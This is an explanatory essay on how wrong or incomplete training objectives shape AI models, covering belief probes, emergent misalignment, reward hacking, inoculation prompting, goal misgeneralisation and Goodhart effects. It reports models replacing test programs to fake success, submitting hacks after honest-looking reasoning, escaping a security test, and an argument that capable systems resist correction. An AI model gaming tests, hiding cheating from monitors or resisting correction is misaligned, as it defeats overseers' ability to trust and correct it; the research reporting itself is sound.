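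The closest experiment used demonstrations instead of rewards. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, to state a false version of each of 12 facts about current events that it clearly had right beforehand. They generated the training answers in two ways. For "instructed" data, they told a model to answer according to the false version and never admit that it was false. For "immersive" data, they described a world in which the false version was true, along with its consequences. They removed these instructions before training, leaving only the questions and answers.

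The researchers measured belief with a probe trained to score how true a statement seems to the model. For each fact, they subtracted the average score of the false statements from that of the true ones. A positive difference means the true statements still score higher on average.

Models trained either way stated the false version when asked. After immersive training, the probe rated the false version as truer in most models. After instructed training, it more often still rated the true version higher. Models can therefore give the same false answer while having different internal states, and a coherent story seems to change belief more deeply than an order to say something.

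Even a negative result shows only that the false version outranks the true one, which may still be in the model. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Removing the additional weights would restore the original model completely. The researchers didn't test training all the weights or training on rewards, either of which might have a different effect.

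### How far can we trust a probe?

A probe may find a fact that the network doesn't use, or miss one that it holds. There may also be no single measure of what a model believes. In another experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on wrong answers to many questions in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The models then wrote wrong answers to new questions, but when they chose between a right and a wrong answer, they still gave the right one a higher probability. The more absurd the training answers had been, the worse the truthfulness probe became at telling true answers from false ones. Each measure alone would have led to a different conclusion about what the models believed.

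The answer researchers find also depends on which layer they examine. In *The Wrong Kind of Right*, the earlier layers held the right answer and the last ones held the wrong one. Jiaqi Deng's *Wrong Before Right* (2026) found the reverse in other models and tasks, which favored the wrong answer partway through the network before the late layers corrected it. Post-training made this temporary error larger in Qwen2.5 models and smaller in Llama-3-8B. A middle layer is therefore not a reliable record of what a model knows, since it may hold only an unfinished calculation.

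A probe is also trained with a loss function, on statements labeled true or false. If the people who rated "Sydney" as correct also wrote and labeled those statements, the probe would learn to detect what those people call true. In practice, researchers use statements that nobody disputes and hope the probe also works on harder ones. The best evidence that a model uses a fact comes from interventions, such as disabling attention heads and seeing whether the answer changes.

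### From insecure code to bad behaviour in general

The third outcome, a broader disposition, became a major research topic after a 2025 study by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned language models (trained finished models a little further) on programming answers that contained security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but their answers on topics unrelated to programming also changed, and included malicious advice and claims that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this broader change emergent misalignment.

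*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls from the study. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it. Training on insecure code also didn't have the effect when the user had asked for the code in an educational setting. That code had the same kind of flaws, but the model had a good reason to write them. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and it can be much weaker in other models. A later replication on Olmo-32B, an open model, raised its overall misalignment score by only about 4%.

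Even harmless training answers can cause emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unusual tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and found some emergent misalignment. Training it to express popular tastes had no such effect.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a much larger effect with wrong answers. They sorted their training answers into five levels of wrongness. When the question was where to see the Eiffel Tower, the answers ranged from Madrid to floating in the Gulf of Mexico. As the mathematics answers got worse, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%, while the model's general abilities hardly changed. Models trained on correct answers gave misaligned replies at the normal rate.

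The researchers suggest that the misalignment comes from a conflict between what a model states and what it still believes. Across the 12 single facts, models trained on instructed data were more misaligned when they retained the true version more strongly (a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another). For 11 of the 12 facts, immersive training caused less misalignment than instructed training, even though the model learned to state the same falsehood. If the researchers are right, a model that retains the truth but doesn't express it may be more likely to develop a bad disposition than one that fully believes the falsehood.

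That is still a correlation across a small number of facts, and the two kinds of training data differed in wording as well as in how much the model believed the false facts after training. But the comparison shows that developers can't rely on screening the data. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and a method based on the model's internal activity gave both kinds similar scores.

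A bad disposition can also be easy to miss after training. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code whose prompts contained a marker and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. The model gave misaligned answers when the marker was present and normal ones when it wasn't, so someone testing it without the marker would have found nothing wrong.

### Does cheating on tests spread?

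These experiments trained models on example answers. In reinforcement learning, a model finds its own way to earn the reward, and sometimes it cheats, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a model may write a program that exits with a "success" signal before the tests have run. If the grader checks only that signal, the program earns the same reward as working code.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied what else a model learns when it learns to hack its reward. They gave a model information about such hacks, either in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents that described them, and then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic used for its real models. The model learned to hack and also became misaligned on all of the researchers' tests, including tests for sabotage, cooperating with malicious people and pretending to share its developers'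 aims. Training on the documents alone did not cause the misalignment. Preventing the hacking, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that the hack was allowed all helped.

Anthropic's training system is private, so two teams have tried similar experiments with open models. In Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the UK AI Security Institute trained four models on programming problems with three possible hacks. Hacking was common, but misalignment was inconsistent. The table shows two runs of each model that learned to hack after training on synthetic documents.

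| Model | Overall misalignment rate | Rate on the "Frame Colleague" test |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% |

Most of the increase came from one test. The Olmo 7B comparison models, which had the same training but with the hacks disabled, also drifted slightly towards misalignment. In two of the four models, the synthetic documents raised misalignment before reinforcement learning began, so not all of the misalignment came from the reward.

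Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, left out the documents and let Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B discover hacks in a wide range of coding environments. Both models came to cheat frequently. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Both models also hacked more in environments they hadn't seen before. But on tests of wider misalignment, including Anthropic's, their scores started near zero and stayed close to there.

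Both models could become misaligned, since ordinary fine-tuning on bad examples made them so. Yudelson and Ivanov think their training taught the models a collection of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, rather than a new character. The two teams' results may differ because synthetic documents teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait, which it may associate with being malicious. A model that discovers the hacks one by one might not make that connection. The teams also used different models and training settings, and Yudelson and Ivanov say their training may have been too weak.

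A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show which lesson it has learned. Golechha and colleagues sometimes added a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when a model's probabilities move far from those it started with. With a high penalty, some models worked on an honest solution in their reasoning and then submitted a hack. The researchers tested this on only a few runs, but the result is plausible because honest-looking reasoning stays closer to what the original model would have written.

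### Why the same reward can teach different lessons

Telling a model that a hack is allowed changes what the hack means in context, but not the reward for it. A model rewarded for hacking has disobeyed if the prompt forbids hacking, but has done nothing wrong if the prompt permits it.

Tan and colleagues call this technique inoculation prompting and studied it with fine-tuning. In a simple case, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned to do both. When they instead added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out of the test, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

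The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising. We can estimate this effect roughly by treating the choice of language as a single prediction, with the usual cross-entropy loss and gradient. Suppose the model normally answers in Spanish 1% of the time, but does so 95% of the time when told to.

| Training prompt | Probability of Spanish | Loss | Size of the gradient |
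|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| "You always speak in Spanish" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The instruction leaves little for training to correct, so the model's general behavior barely changes. The model still doesn't predict the capital letters, so it learns to produce them.

The technique also worked on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced misbehaviour in tests without the instruction, though the model still learned to write insecure code. The instruction had to describe the behaviour; a similar one that didn't mention errors in the code made no difference. A separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports a similar result for training that favoured answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompt asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it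 would have without the request, but hardly any briefer.

Results from reinforcement learning are less consistent. When Golechha and colleagues tried six prompts, models learned to hack with all of them, and the highest misalignment on two tests came from the prompts that were supposed to prevent it. In a reply to a reader, they agreed that the low rates and wide margins of error made it hard to conclude much. Yudelson and Ivanov tried the opposite approach with a model that had already learned to hack, telling it that hacking was unsafe and completely unacceptable. Hacking fell for a while and then recovered, but the model didn't become more misaligned in other ways.

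Inoculation may also hide a trait instead of preventing it. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still bring out the wider misalignment. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that suppressed behaviour was more likely to return when a prompt put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. The study covered only two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models and showed only a correlation.

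These results weaken the claim that the loss alone determines what a model learns. Changing the prompt arguably changes the objective, since the prompt is part of the training data, but Tan and colleagues also ran an experiment in which only the model's earlier training differed. They taught a model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". An inoculation prompt that relied on this association worked after the model had learned it, but not before, even though the prompt, the training answers and the loss formula were the same in both cases.

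This doesn't affect the argument about the two hospitals, whose models had identical training throughout. The earlier training also used a loss, but developers who inspect only the current reward can't tell whether a model will learn a trick for passing tests or a habit of deceiving people. They would also need to know how the model interprets the situation where it earns the reward.

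## How does a wrong objective relate to other specification failures?

A model can fail even when its objective is right. It may be too simple for the task, it may learn the wrong rule when several fit its training data, or the world may change after training. These failures can look like the result of a wrong objective, but they need different fixes.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to rank the patients in its emergency department by how urgently they need treatment. The developers train it on most of the hospital's past records and set the rest aside. The loss on those records, called the held-out loss, shows how well the model handles new patients, provided they resemble the ones in training.

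### Five ways a triage model can fail

The hospital's objective could be wrong. Suppose the developers label patients as urgent if the intensive care unit admitted them within a day, but the unit seldom admits anyone over 85. The model will rank very old patients too low. The held-out records contain the same admission decisions, so testing on them won't reveal the error, and training on more records will only make the wrong predictions more certain. The program that predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their need for it had this fault.

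Now suppose the labels are perfect but the model, which adds up points for each measurement, is too simple to represent the truth. A normal pulse is usually reassuring in a patient who may be bleeding internally, but much less so if the patient takes beta blockers, which slow the heart. The model has to give a normal pulse the same number of points in both cases, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. Its held-out loss will be higher than necessary, but the developers may not realise this until they train a more flexible model and compare the two.

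Training a flexible model can be underspecified, meaning that it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Suppose the sickest patients have abnormal blood results and also tend to have their blood tested at unusual hours. A model could rely on the results, the hour or a mixture of both and get the same held-out loss, but these models would perform differently once the hospital changed its testing schedule.

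Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Suppose the hospital's system can also assign doctors and order tests, and its reward depends on how well patients recover. During training, an experienced nurse suggests a ranking that is nearly always right, and the system learns to follow it. When a trainee replaces the nurse, the system efficiently carries out the trainee's mistakes, even though it was only ever rewarded for patients' recovery.

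Finally, a distribution shift is a change in the inputs, or in how they relate to the right answers, between training and use. A new virus might leave patients with dangerously little oxygen in their blood but no obvious trouble breathing. In the old records, patients who breathed comfortably were rarely in danger, so the model ranks the new patients too low. The model was right about the patients in its records, which contained no sign of the virus.

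| Failure | What is wrong | Does held-out loss reveal it? | Does more of the same data fix it? | Does a better loss fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Labels record admissions, not urgency | No | No | Only if the formula was at fault |
| Model unable to represent the truth | Adding up points can't allow for the drug | Only by comparison with a better model | No | No, but it can change which patients the model gets wrong |
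| Underspecification | Blood results and testing hours predict equally well | No | Only if it includes cases where the two disagree | Yes, if it penalises relying on the hour |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The system follows the nurse | No | Only if it includes cases where the nurse is wrong | Seldom, because the reward was already right |
| Distribution shift | Old records don't describe the new virus | No | No | No |

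Held-out loss reveals so little because the held-out records come from the same hospital, years and labelling procedure as the training records. The failures also overlap, because underspecification and goal misgeneralisation often do no harm until conditions change, so a distribution shift may expose them.

Statisticians divide the gap between a trained model's loss and the lowest possible loss into three parts. Approximation error comes from a model's inability to represent the truth, estimation error from limited or unrepresentative data, and optimisation error from training that stops before it finds the best weights. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses this division to argue that no trained model fully satisfies its objective. Suppose the lowest possible loss on new patients is 0.20, the best points-based model would reach 0.26, the points-based model that best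 fits the hospital's records would reach 0.28, and training stops at 0.29. The three errors are then 0.06, 0.02 and 0.01. If the labels record intensive-care admissions, though, a model with none of these errors would still rank very old patients too low.

### Fifteen models with almost the same score

The testing-hours example resembles a real case. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The data came from the health records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained 15 versions of the model, with five random seeds for each of three network types. On held-out records, all 15 scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure of how well a model finds real cases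 while avoiding false alarms.

Doctors diagnose the condition from creatinine, a substance in the blood. Most patients have it measured in the morning, along with many routine tests. Patients who need closer watching may be tested at other times, often with a shorter list of tests. The time of a test and the list it belongs to therefore carry some information about risk, but they also depend on how a hospital organises its work.

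D'Amour and colleagues shifted the times in the test records and then removed the blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. The scores fell and spread further apart. In two networks that differed only in their random seed, most of the decisions that changed in one did not change in the other. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without any time stamps did just as well on the original held-out records. Models therefore didn't need to rely on the hour to score well, but nothing in the objective penalized doing so.

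The researchers distinguish underspecification from cases in which the training data favour the wrong rule. Surgeons sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and one image classifier relied heavily on the ink. The marks may reflect things the surgeon knew that the photograph doesn't show, so the best possible predictor on that dataset has to use them, and every well-trained model would have the same defect. With underspecification, models trained in the same way can behave differently, so retraining with new random seeds is a useful test.

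The test can miss cases, however. If a network's inductive bias always favours the same shortcut, the network will learn it with every seed, even if the data also allow a better rule. This happened in the goal-misgeneralisation experiments described below.

Underspecification doesn't require a large network. D'Amour and colleagues also simulated an epidemic with a standard model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate

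β − 1/D.

Early case counts show this rate but not β or D separately. Suppose infections grow at 0.2 per day. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days fits, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days. By the model's equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 4.5% in the second. A hospital couldn't plan its beds from even exact early counts, but a separate study of how long patients stay infectious would distinguish the two cases.

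Language models have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions differed only in their random seeds. The researchers measured how closely each version's judgements about men and women in various occupations followed the actual share of women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and accuracy on the main task hardly predicted it. A developer could therefore choose a version that relies less on gender without losing much accuracy, but only if they thought to measure that reliance.

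### Skilled at the wrong task

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated goal misgeneralisation with CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

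They suggest two preconditions. First, training must be varied enough that the agent learns skills that work in new environments rather than memorising moves. Second, there must be a proxy that correlates with the reward in training but not later. Neither is unusual, so the outcome depends largely on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning. It also requires that the model could have done the intended task in the new situation with little further training. If the model couldn't, the failure is one of capability. The table combines examples from both groups of researchers.

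| System | Intended goal | Goal it appeared to pursue | What exposed the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | Reach the coin | Reach the right-hand end | Coins in random places |
| Maze agent | Reach the cheese | Reach the top right corner | Cheese in random places |
| Key-and-chest agent | Open chests | Collect keys | More keys than chests |
| Apple-collecting agent | Collect apples and avoid monsters | Collect apples and shields | No monsters left |
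| Gopher, a language model | Calculate a sum, asking only for unknown values | Ask something, then calculate | No unknown values |

Gopher saw ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknown values. When a user then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues studied a case that resembles the triage system and its nurse. Their agent earned a reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with one that used a wrong order, the agent kept following and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its own reward. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing useful. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1, while the agent that followed the wrong expert scored far below zero, so getting stuck was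 the better outcome.

The information an agent fails to learn is sometimes present in training. The apple-collecting agent was rewarded for collecting apples and never for picking up shields. It trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were useful, so a tendency to collect too many shields reduced its reward only slightly. In 200-step games, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Training on 100-step games fixed the problem.

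Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels also made agents much more likely to go for the coin. The maze agent needed more variety. It still relied on location when the cheese could appear anywhere in a small region near the corner, and stopped only when the region was quite large.

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is an error depends on whether the designers cared about shape or colour, and the reward was consistent with either.

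If the objective is misspecified, some unintended behaviour scores better than the intended one. If the problem is underspecified, as in most cases of goal misgeneralisation, the intended behaviour is among the best, but another behaviour ties with it or comes close. Changing the labels or the reward can fix misspecification. Fixing underspecification requires new examples that separate these behaviours, or a learner with a different inductive bias.

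Shah and colleagues use "goal" loosely, for any task that the model's behaviour accomplishes well, whether or not anything inside the model represents that task. Several goals may fit the same behaviour. For example, the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, although further experiments favoured the simpler explanation that it had learned to move right.

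The distinction matters for repairs because making a system more skilled can make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a system that predicts the results of its actions and uses a learned reward model to choose between them. Better predictions normally make such a system more reliable, but if the reward model is systematically biased, they make the system better at pursuing the wrong goal.

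### Inner and outer alignment

In 2018, safety researchers at DeepMind distinguished three specifications of an AI system. The ideal specification is what its designers want. The design specification is what they use to build it, such as a reward function. The revealed specification is the one that best describes what the system does. In the triage example, the hospital might want to treat the sickest patients first, reward a system for matching past admissions, and end up with one that follows the nurse. A wrong objective is a gap between the ideal and design specifications. The other failures in the example appear as gaps between the design specification and what the system does in use.

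A year later, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the terms "outer alignment", for the match between the objective and the designers' intention, and "inner alignment", for the match between the objective and the trained model's own goal. They meant the terms for models that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal. Others now use the terms more loosely. Maier and colleagues, for example, use "inner misalignment" for any difference between a trained model and the best solution to its objective, including ordinary training error.

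The boundary between inner and outer misalignment is hard to draw consistently. *A misalignment taxonomy*, a forum post, lists five kinds of inner misalignment and two of outer. It classes a bias in the gradient, which steers the model away from the objective, as inner, but one reader replied that this was plainly an outer failure. Another pointed out that any failure to generalise could count as a failure to specify the right training, and suggested asking only whether the objective departs from the intention or the model departs from the objective. That works better, but the answer still depends on what counts as the objective. If it includes the choice of training levels, the designers of CoinRun's levels are partly to blame for the agent's behaviour.

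*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a reward function to a contract that can't cover every situation, and treats side effects, reward hacking and differences between training and use as forms of one problem, misalignment. Grouping them this way is convenient for discussing the harm to people, but less so for finding its cause.

Alex Turner, who also objected to treating a loss as the description of a goal, thinks the split between inner and outer alignment gives developers two very hard tasks that may be unnecessary: writing an objective that captures everything they want, then training a model to pursue exactly that objective. A reward might produce a good model without fully describing good behaviour. For example, a swimming teacher may praise beginners for blowing bubbles under water because it helps them learn to swim, even though blowing bubbles isn't the goal.

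Turner's objection is persuasive against the idea that safety requires a perfect objective, but the objective still matters. A teacher who praised pupils for holding others under water would get a bad result. The inner–outer distinction is most useful after something has gone wrong, when developers need to know whether the intended behaviour would have earned a good score.

### How a wrong model of people becomes a wrong objective

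One kind of failure can also cause another. In the essay *Latent Variables and Model Mis-specification*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt warned that a model can predict observations well and still be wrong about the hidden quantities behind them. What people value is one such quantity. Developers who infer it from people's choices need a model of how people choose, and if that model is wrong, the inferred values can be wrong too.

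Suppose the hospital wants to learn its triage priorities from nurses. The nurses consider a patient with a suspected heart attack and an elderly patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, to be equally urgent. When they recognise both conditions, they choose each patient first half the time. But they fail to recognise the sepsis in 40% of cases, and then they always choose the heart patient. Overall they choose the heart patient in

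0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%

of cases. The developers assume that nurses always recognise how ill a patient is, and they fit the Bradley–Terry formula, as they would for a reward model. A split of 70 to 30 implies a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of the heart patient.

The fitted model predicts the nurses' choices perfectly, even on held-out records, and more records only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise. But the true difference is zero, and the error comes entirely from treating the nurses' ignorance as a preference. If the hospital uses the inferred values as a reward, a system that recognises every case of sepsis will still put the heart patient first.

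*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) summarises a mathematical result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) that shows how general the difficulty is. Behaviour alone doesn't reveal the preferences of people who act irrationally, because the same choices always fit several combinations of preferences and mistakes. In the triage example, the developers could tell the nurses' preferences from their mistakes by testing how often they recognise sepsis, but the developers would have to suspect a problem first.

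The system in this example also does more damage than the nurses. They put the heart patient first 70% of the time, while the system does so every time because it always picks the higher value.

### When does optimisation enlarge a small error?

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable when people make it a target. How badly the measure fails depends on the kind of error in it and on how hard someone searches for a high score.

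Suppose the hospital scores possible staffing plans with a proxy equal to each plan's true value plus an error. Value and error are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the highest score among 1,000 plans averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each makes up half of the winning score, and the chosen plan's true value averages about 2.3.

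The hospital therefore gets only half the value the score predicted, but it still does much better than by choosing at random. If the error's variance were σ² instead of 1, the true value would make up a fraction 1/(1 + σ²) of the winning score, however many plans the hospital compared. With errors half as large, this fraction would be 80%.

The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose every error is at least 1 and the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x². The table shows approximate averages for the winning plan.

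| Plans compared | Score, normal error | True value, normal error | True value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

With a million plans, the largest error is typically about 1,200, while the largest true value is about 5. The search therefore picks the plan with the largest error, and that plan's true value is close to that of a plan picked at random. A small amount of searching brings some benefit, but the benefit disappears as the search continues.

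Even then, the average result is no worse than a random choice, because error and value are independent. Optimisation does harm when whatever raises the score also lowers the true value. This is common in reward hacking, as when a model fakes passing its tests. Maier and colleagues describe an agent in a boat-racing game that circled to collect points and never finished the race. They also cite tests in which reasoning models, told to beat a strong chess program, often exploited flaws in the software to register a win. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that AI agents that had broken out of a security test seemed to focus mainly on how the test's scorer worked.

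### What the fragility theorems assume

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses one way a higher score can lower true value, when the proxy leaves something out. Its example is a content recommendation service whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four. Because attention and space are limited, the sum of their squares can't exceed 100.

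Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, the other two attributes start at 7, none can fall below zero, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but true utility rises and then falls below its starting point. Someone who checked the service only during the first half would conclude that the proxy worked well.

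In this example the floor at zero limits the damage. The general theorem has no such limit, and it rests on several assumptions:

- The proxy leaves out at least one attribute that people care about.
- People always prefer more of each attribute, and having more of any attribute always uses up some of a limited resource.
- Among the possible states of the world, those above any given level of utility form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
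- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum.
- The system keeps optimising until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Under these conditions, optimizing any such proxy eventually brings utility below any given level, if the floor on the omitted attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition on the set of states is both necessary and sufficient for this result. This condition holds, for example, when each attribute has diminishing returns in a suitable sense.

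The assumption about resources is the most questionable for a hospital. It means lowering any omitted attribute frees resources to improve the proxy. But exhausted nurses make mistakes, so a hospital that ignored their welfare might also treat fewer patients. The assumption becomes more plausible after a system has made all the improvements that require no trade-offs, and a powerful optimiser would reach that point sooner.

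According to Cross and colleagues, the philosopher Sven Neth made another criticism, that a realistic proxy might include everything people care about in a simplified form. Cross and colleagues therefore study proxies that are accurate by some demanding standard but not perfect. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it without limit always leads to the worst outcome available by human standards. They consider three versions of the problem.

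The simplest case has a finite number of possible states, and training limits how often the proxy disagrees with human values across them. Cross and colleagues imagine an agent that controls two railway switches, which gives four states. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. A proxy could agree with people about the first three and give the crash a value of 1. With 20 switches there are over a million states, and a single mistake about the worst one is enough to make the proxy catastrophic. But if people regard some states as perfect, a catastrophic proxy generally has to misjudge all of those as well, so the limit on disagreement can be less strict.

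In the second version, states vary continuously and the proxy must be within a small tolerance of human values almost everywhere. A catastrophic proxy still exists, however small the tolerance. The proof starts with human values and, roughly speaking, adds a very narrow spike at the worst possible state. Random tests would almost never land on the spike, but an unlimited optimiser would end up there.

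The third version addresses Neth's criticism. The proxy includes every attribute and always rewards more of each, but may weight them differently than people do. Suppose a restaurant's manager trains an agent to maximize a proxy that counts both meals served and customer satisfaction. Under some proxies of this kind, the agent would sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. In general, a proxy can be this bad only if people dislike some efficient outcome, meaning one where no attribute could improve without another getting worse. The agent will at least not waste resources. It can reach the very worst outcome only if the set of possibilities has a shape that the researchers describe as "not terribly natural".

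They say something similar about the narrow spike, and they stress that they have proved only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Neural networks tend to learn fairly simple functions, so they seem unlikely to learn a spike exactly at the worst state by accident. Estimating the risk would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible proxy. Cross and colleagues considered assuming that simpler proxies are more likely, but the estimate would then depend on how they measured simplicity.

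The theorems show why an average measure of accuracy can't guarantee safety under unlimited optimisation. Held-out loss is also an average, and a system that seeks the highest score may search among the cases that contribute least to that average.

### Should there be a limit on optimisation?

Maier and colleagues argue that training never fully satisfies an objective and that no objective fully captures what its designers want, so there is always some discrepancy. According to recent mathematical work they cite, the outcome of strong optimisation depends mainly on whether the discrepancy or the true goal has the heavier tail. Optimisation stays useful if the goal does, but becomes useless and may become harmful if the discrepancy does. Nobody can write down the true goal for a general-purpose system, so nobody can calculate in advance where the harm would begin.

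They add that capable systems acting on their own would tend to resist correction, because being switched off or modified usually prevents a system from achieving its goal. Mistakes could then be irreversible. They conclude that developers need a principled way to limit optimisation, either by stopping training early or by restricting what a model can represent.

The premise that some discrepancy always exists is hard to dispute, but it does not by itself show that optimisation is harmful. In the calculation with normal errors, the discrepancy was as large as the true value and optimisation still helped at every scale. The argument therefore depends on heavy tails. Maier and colleagues call the harmful case a plausible default because a discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions the objective omits. That is a reason for concern, but they have no measurements of the tails in real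 systems, and the mathematical results cover only particular families of distributions.

Developers can also look for the turning point by experiment, optimising a proxy in stages, asking people to judge the results of each, and stopping when the results get worse. Cross and colleagues mention research from 2023 that measured this decline in language models and found regular patterns. Maier and colleagues could answer that this method finds the turning point only after a system has passed it, which is acceptable for a badly written summary but not for a system that people can no longer control. The judges may also miss the harm, especially if they share the misconceptions that made the objective wrong.

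If nobody can tell where optimisation becomes harmful, it is also impossible to tell whether a proposed limit on it is low enough. A stricter limit presumably lowers the risk, but it also gives up benefits that might have been safe, and the argument provides no way to weigh the two. Restricting what a model can represent may even add a problem, as it did with the points-based triage model, which was too simple to account for a patient's medication.

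## What can correct a model when its objective is wrong?

In the two-hospital example, biopsies could reveal the disease that X-rays don't show, though nothing in training could. The hospital can use the biopsy results to correct the labels used to train the next model. It can also keep the results out of training and compare them with the model's predictions.

Correcting the labels with biopsy results makes those results part of the objective, which brings back the original difficulty. If the laboratory always misreads one kind of tissue, the model will learn the misreading and still agree perfectly with the biopsies. A large network may also have memorised these particular results, in which case its score on them is little evidence of how well it will do on other patients. Results that the hospital keeps out of training remain a fair test, but the model stays wrong until someone acts on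 them.

### Training on a check or measuring with it

| Problem | If the check is used in training | If the check is kept aside |
|---|---|---|
| The labels lean one way | Training reduces the lean, as far as the check is accurate | The lean shows up, unless the check shares it |
| The model games the check | The good score hides the problem | The gaming earns nothing, so training doesn't encourage it |
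| The check is wrong | The model learns the error | People draw the wrong conclusion, but the model doesn't change |

A check that developers keep out of training is useful only if its information comes from a different source than the training data, so held-out records from the radiologist who labeled that data don't qualify. The inductive bias probe, which tests a model on invented tasks, provides such a check on the model's internal structure.

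Such a check also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a hospital trains 15 models that each miss 10% of cases, tests them all on the same 200 confirmed cases and keeps the best. Chance alone gives each measured rate a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points, so the chosen model will appear to miss only about 6%, though it would still miss about 10% of a fresh sample. Using the 200 cases to choose a model has made them a weak part of the objective, even though no model was trained on them.

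AI companies face this choice with a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Monitors read this text for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to fake a test result. If a grader also lowered the reward for writing such a plan, the model could avoid the penalty by cheating without writing the plan down. OpenAI therefore aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning.

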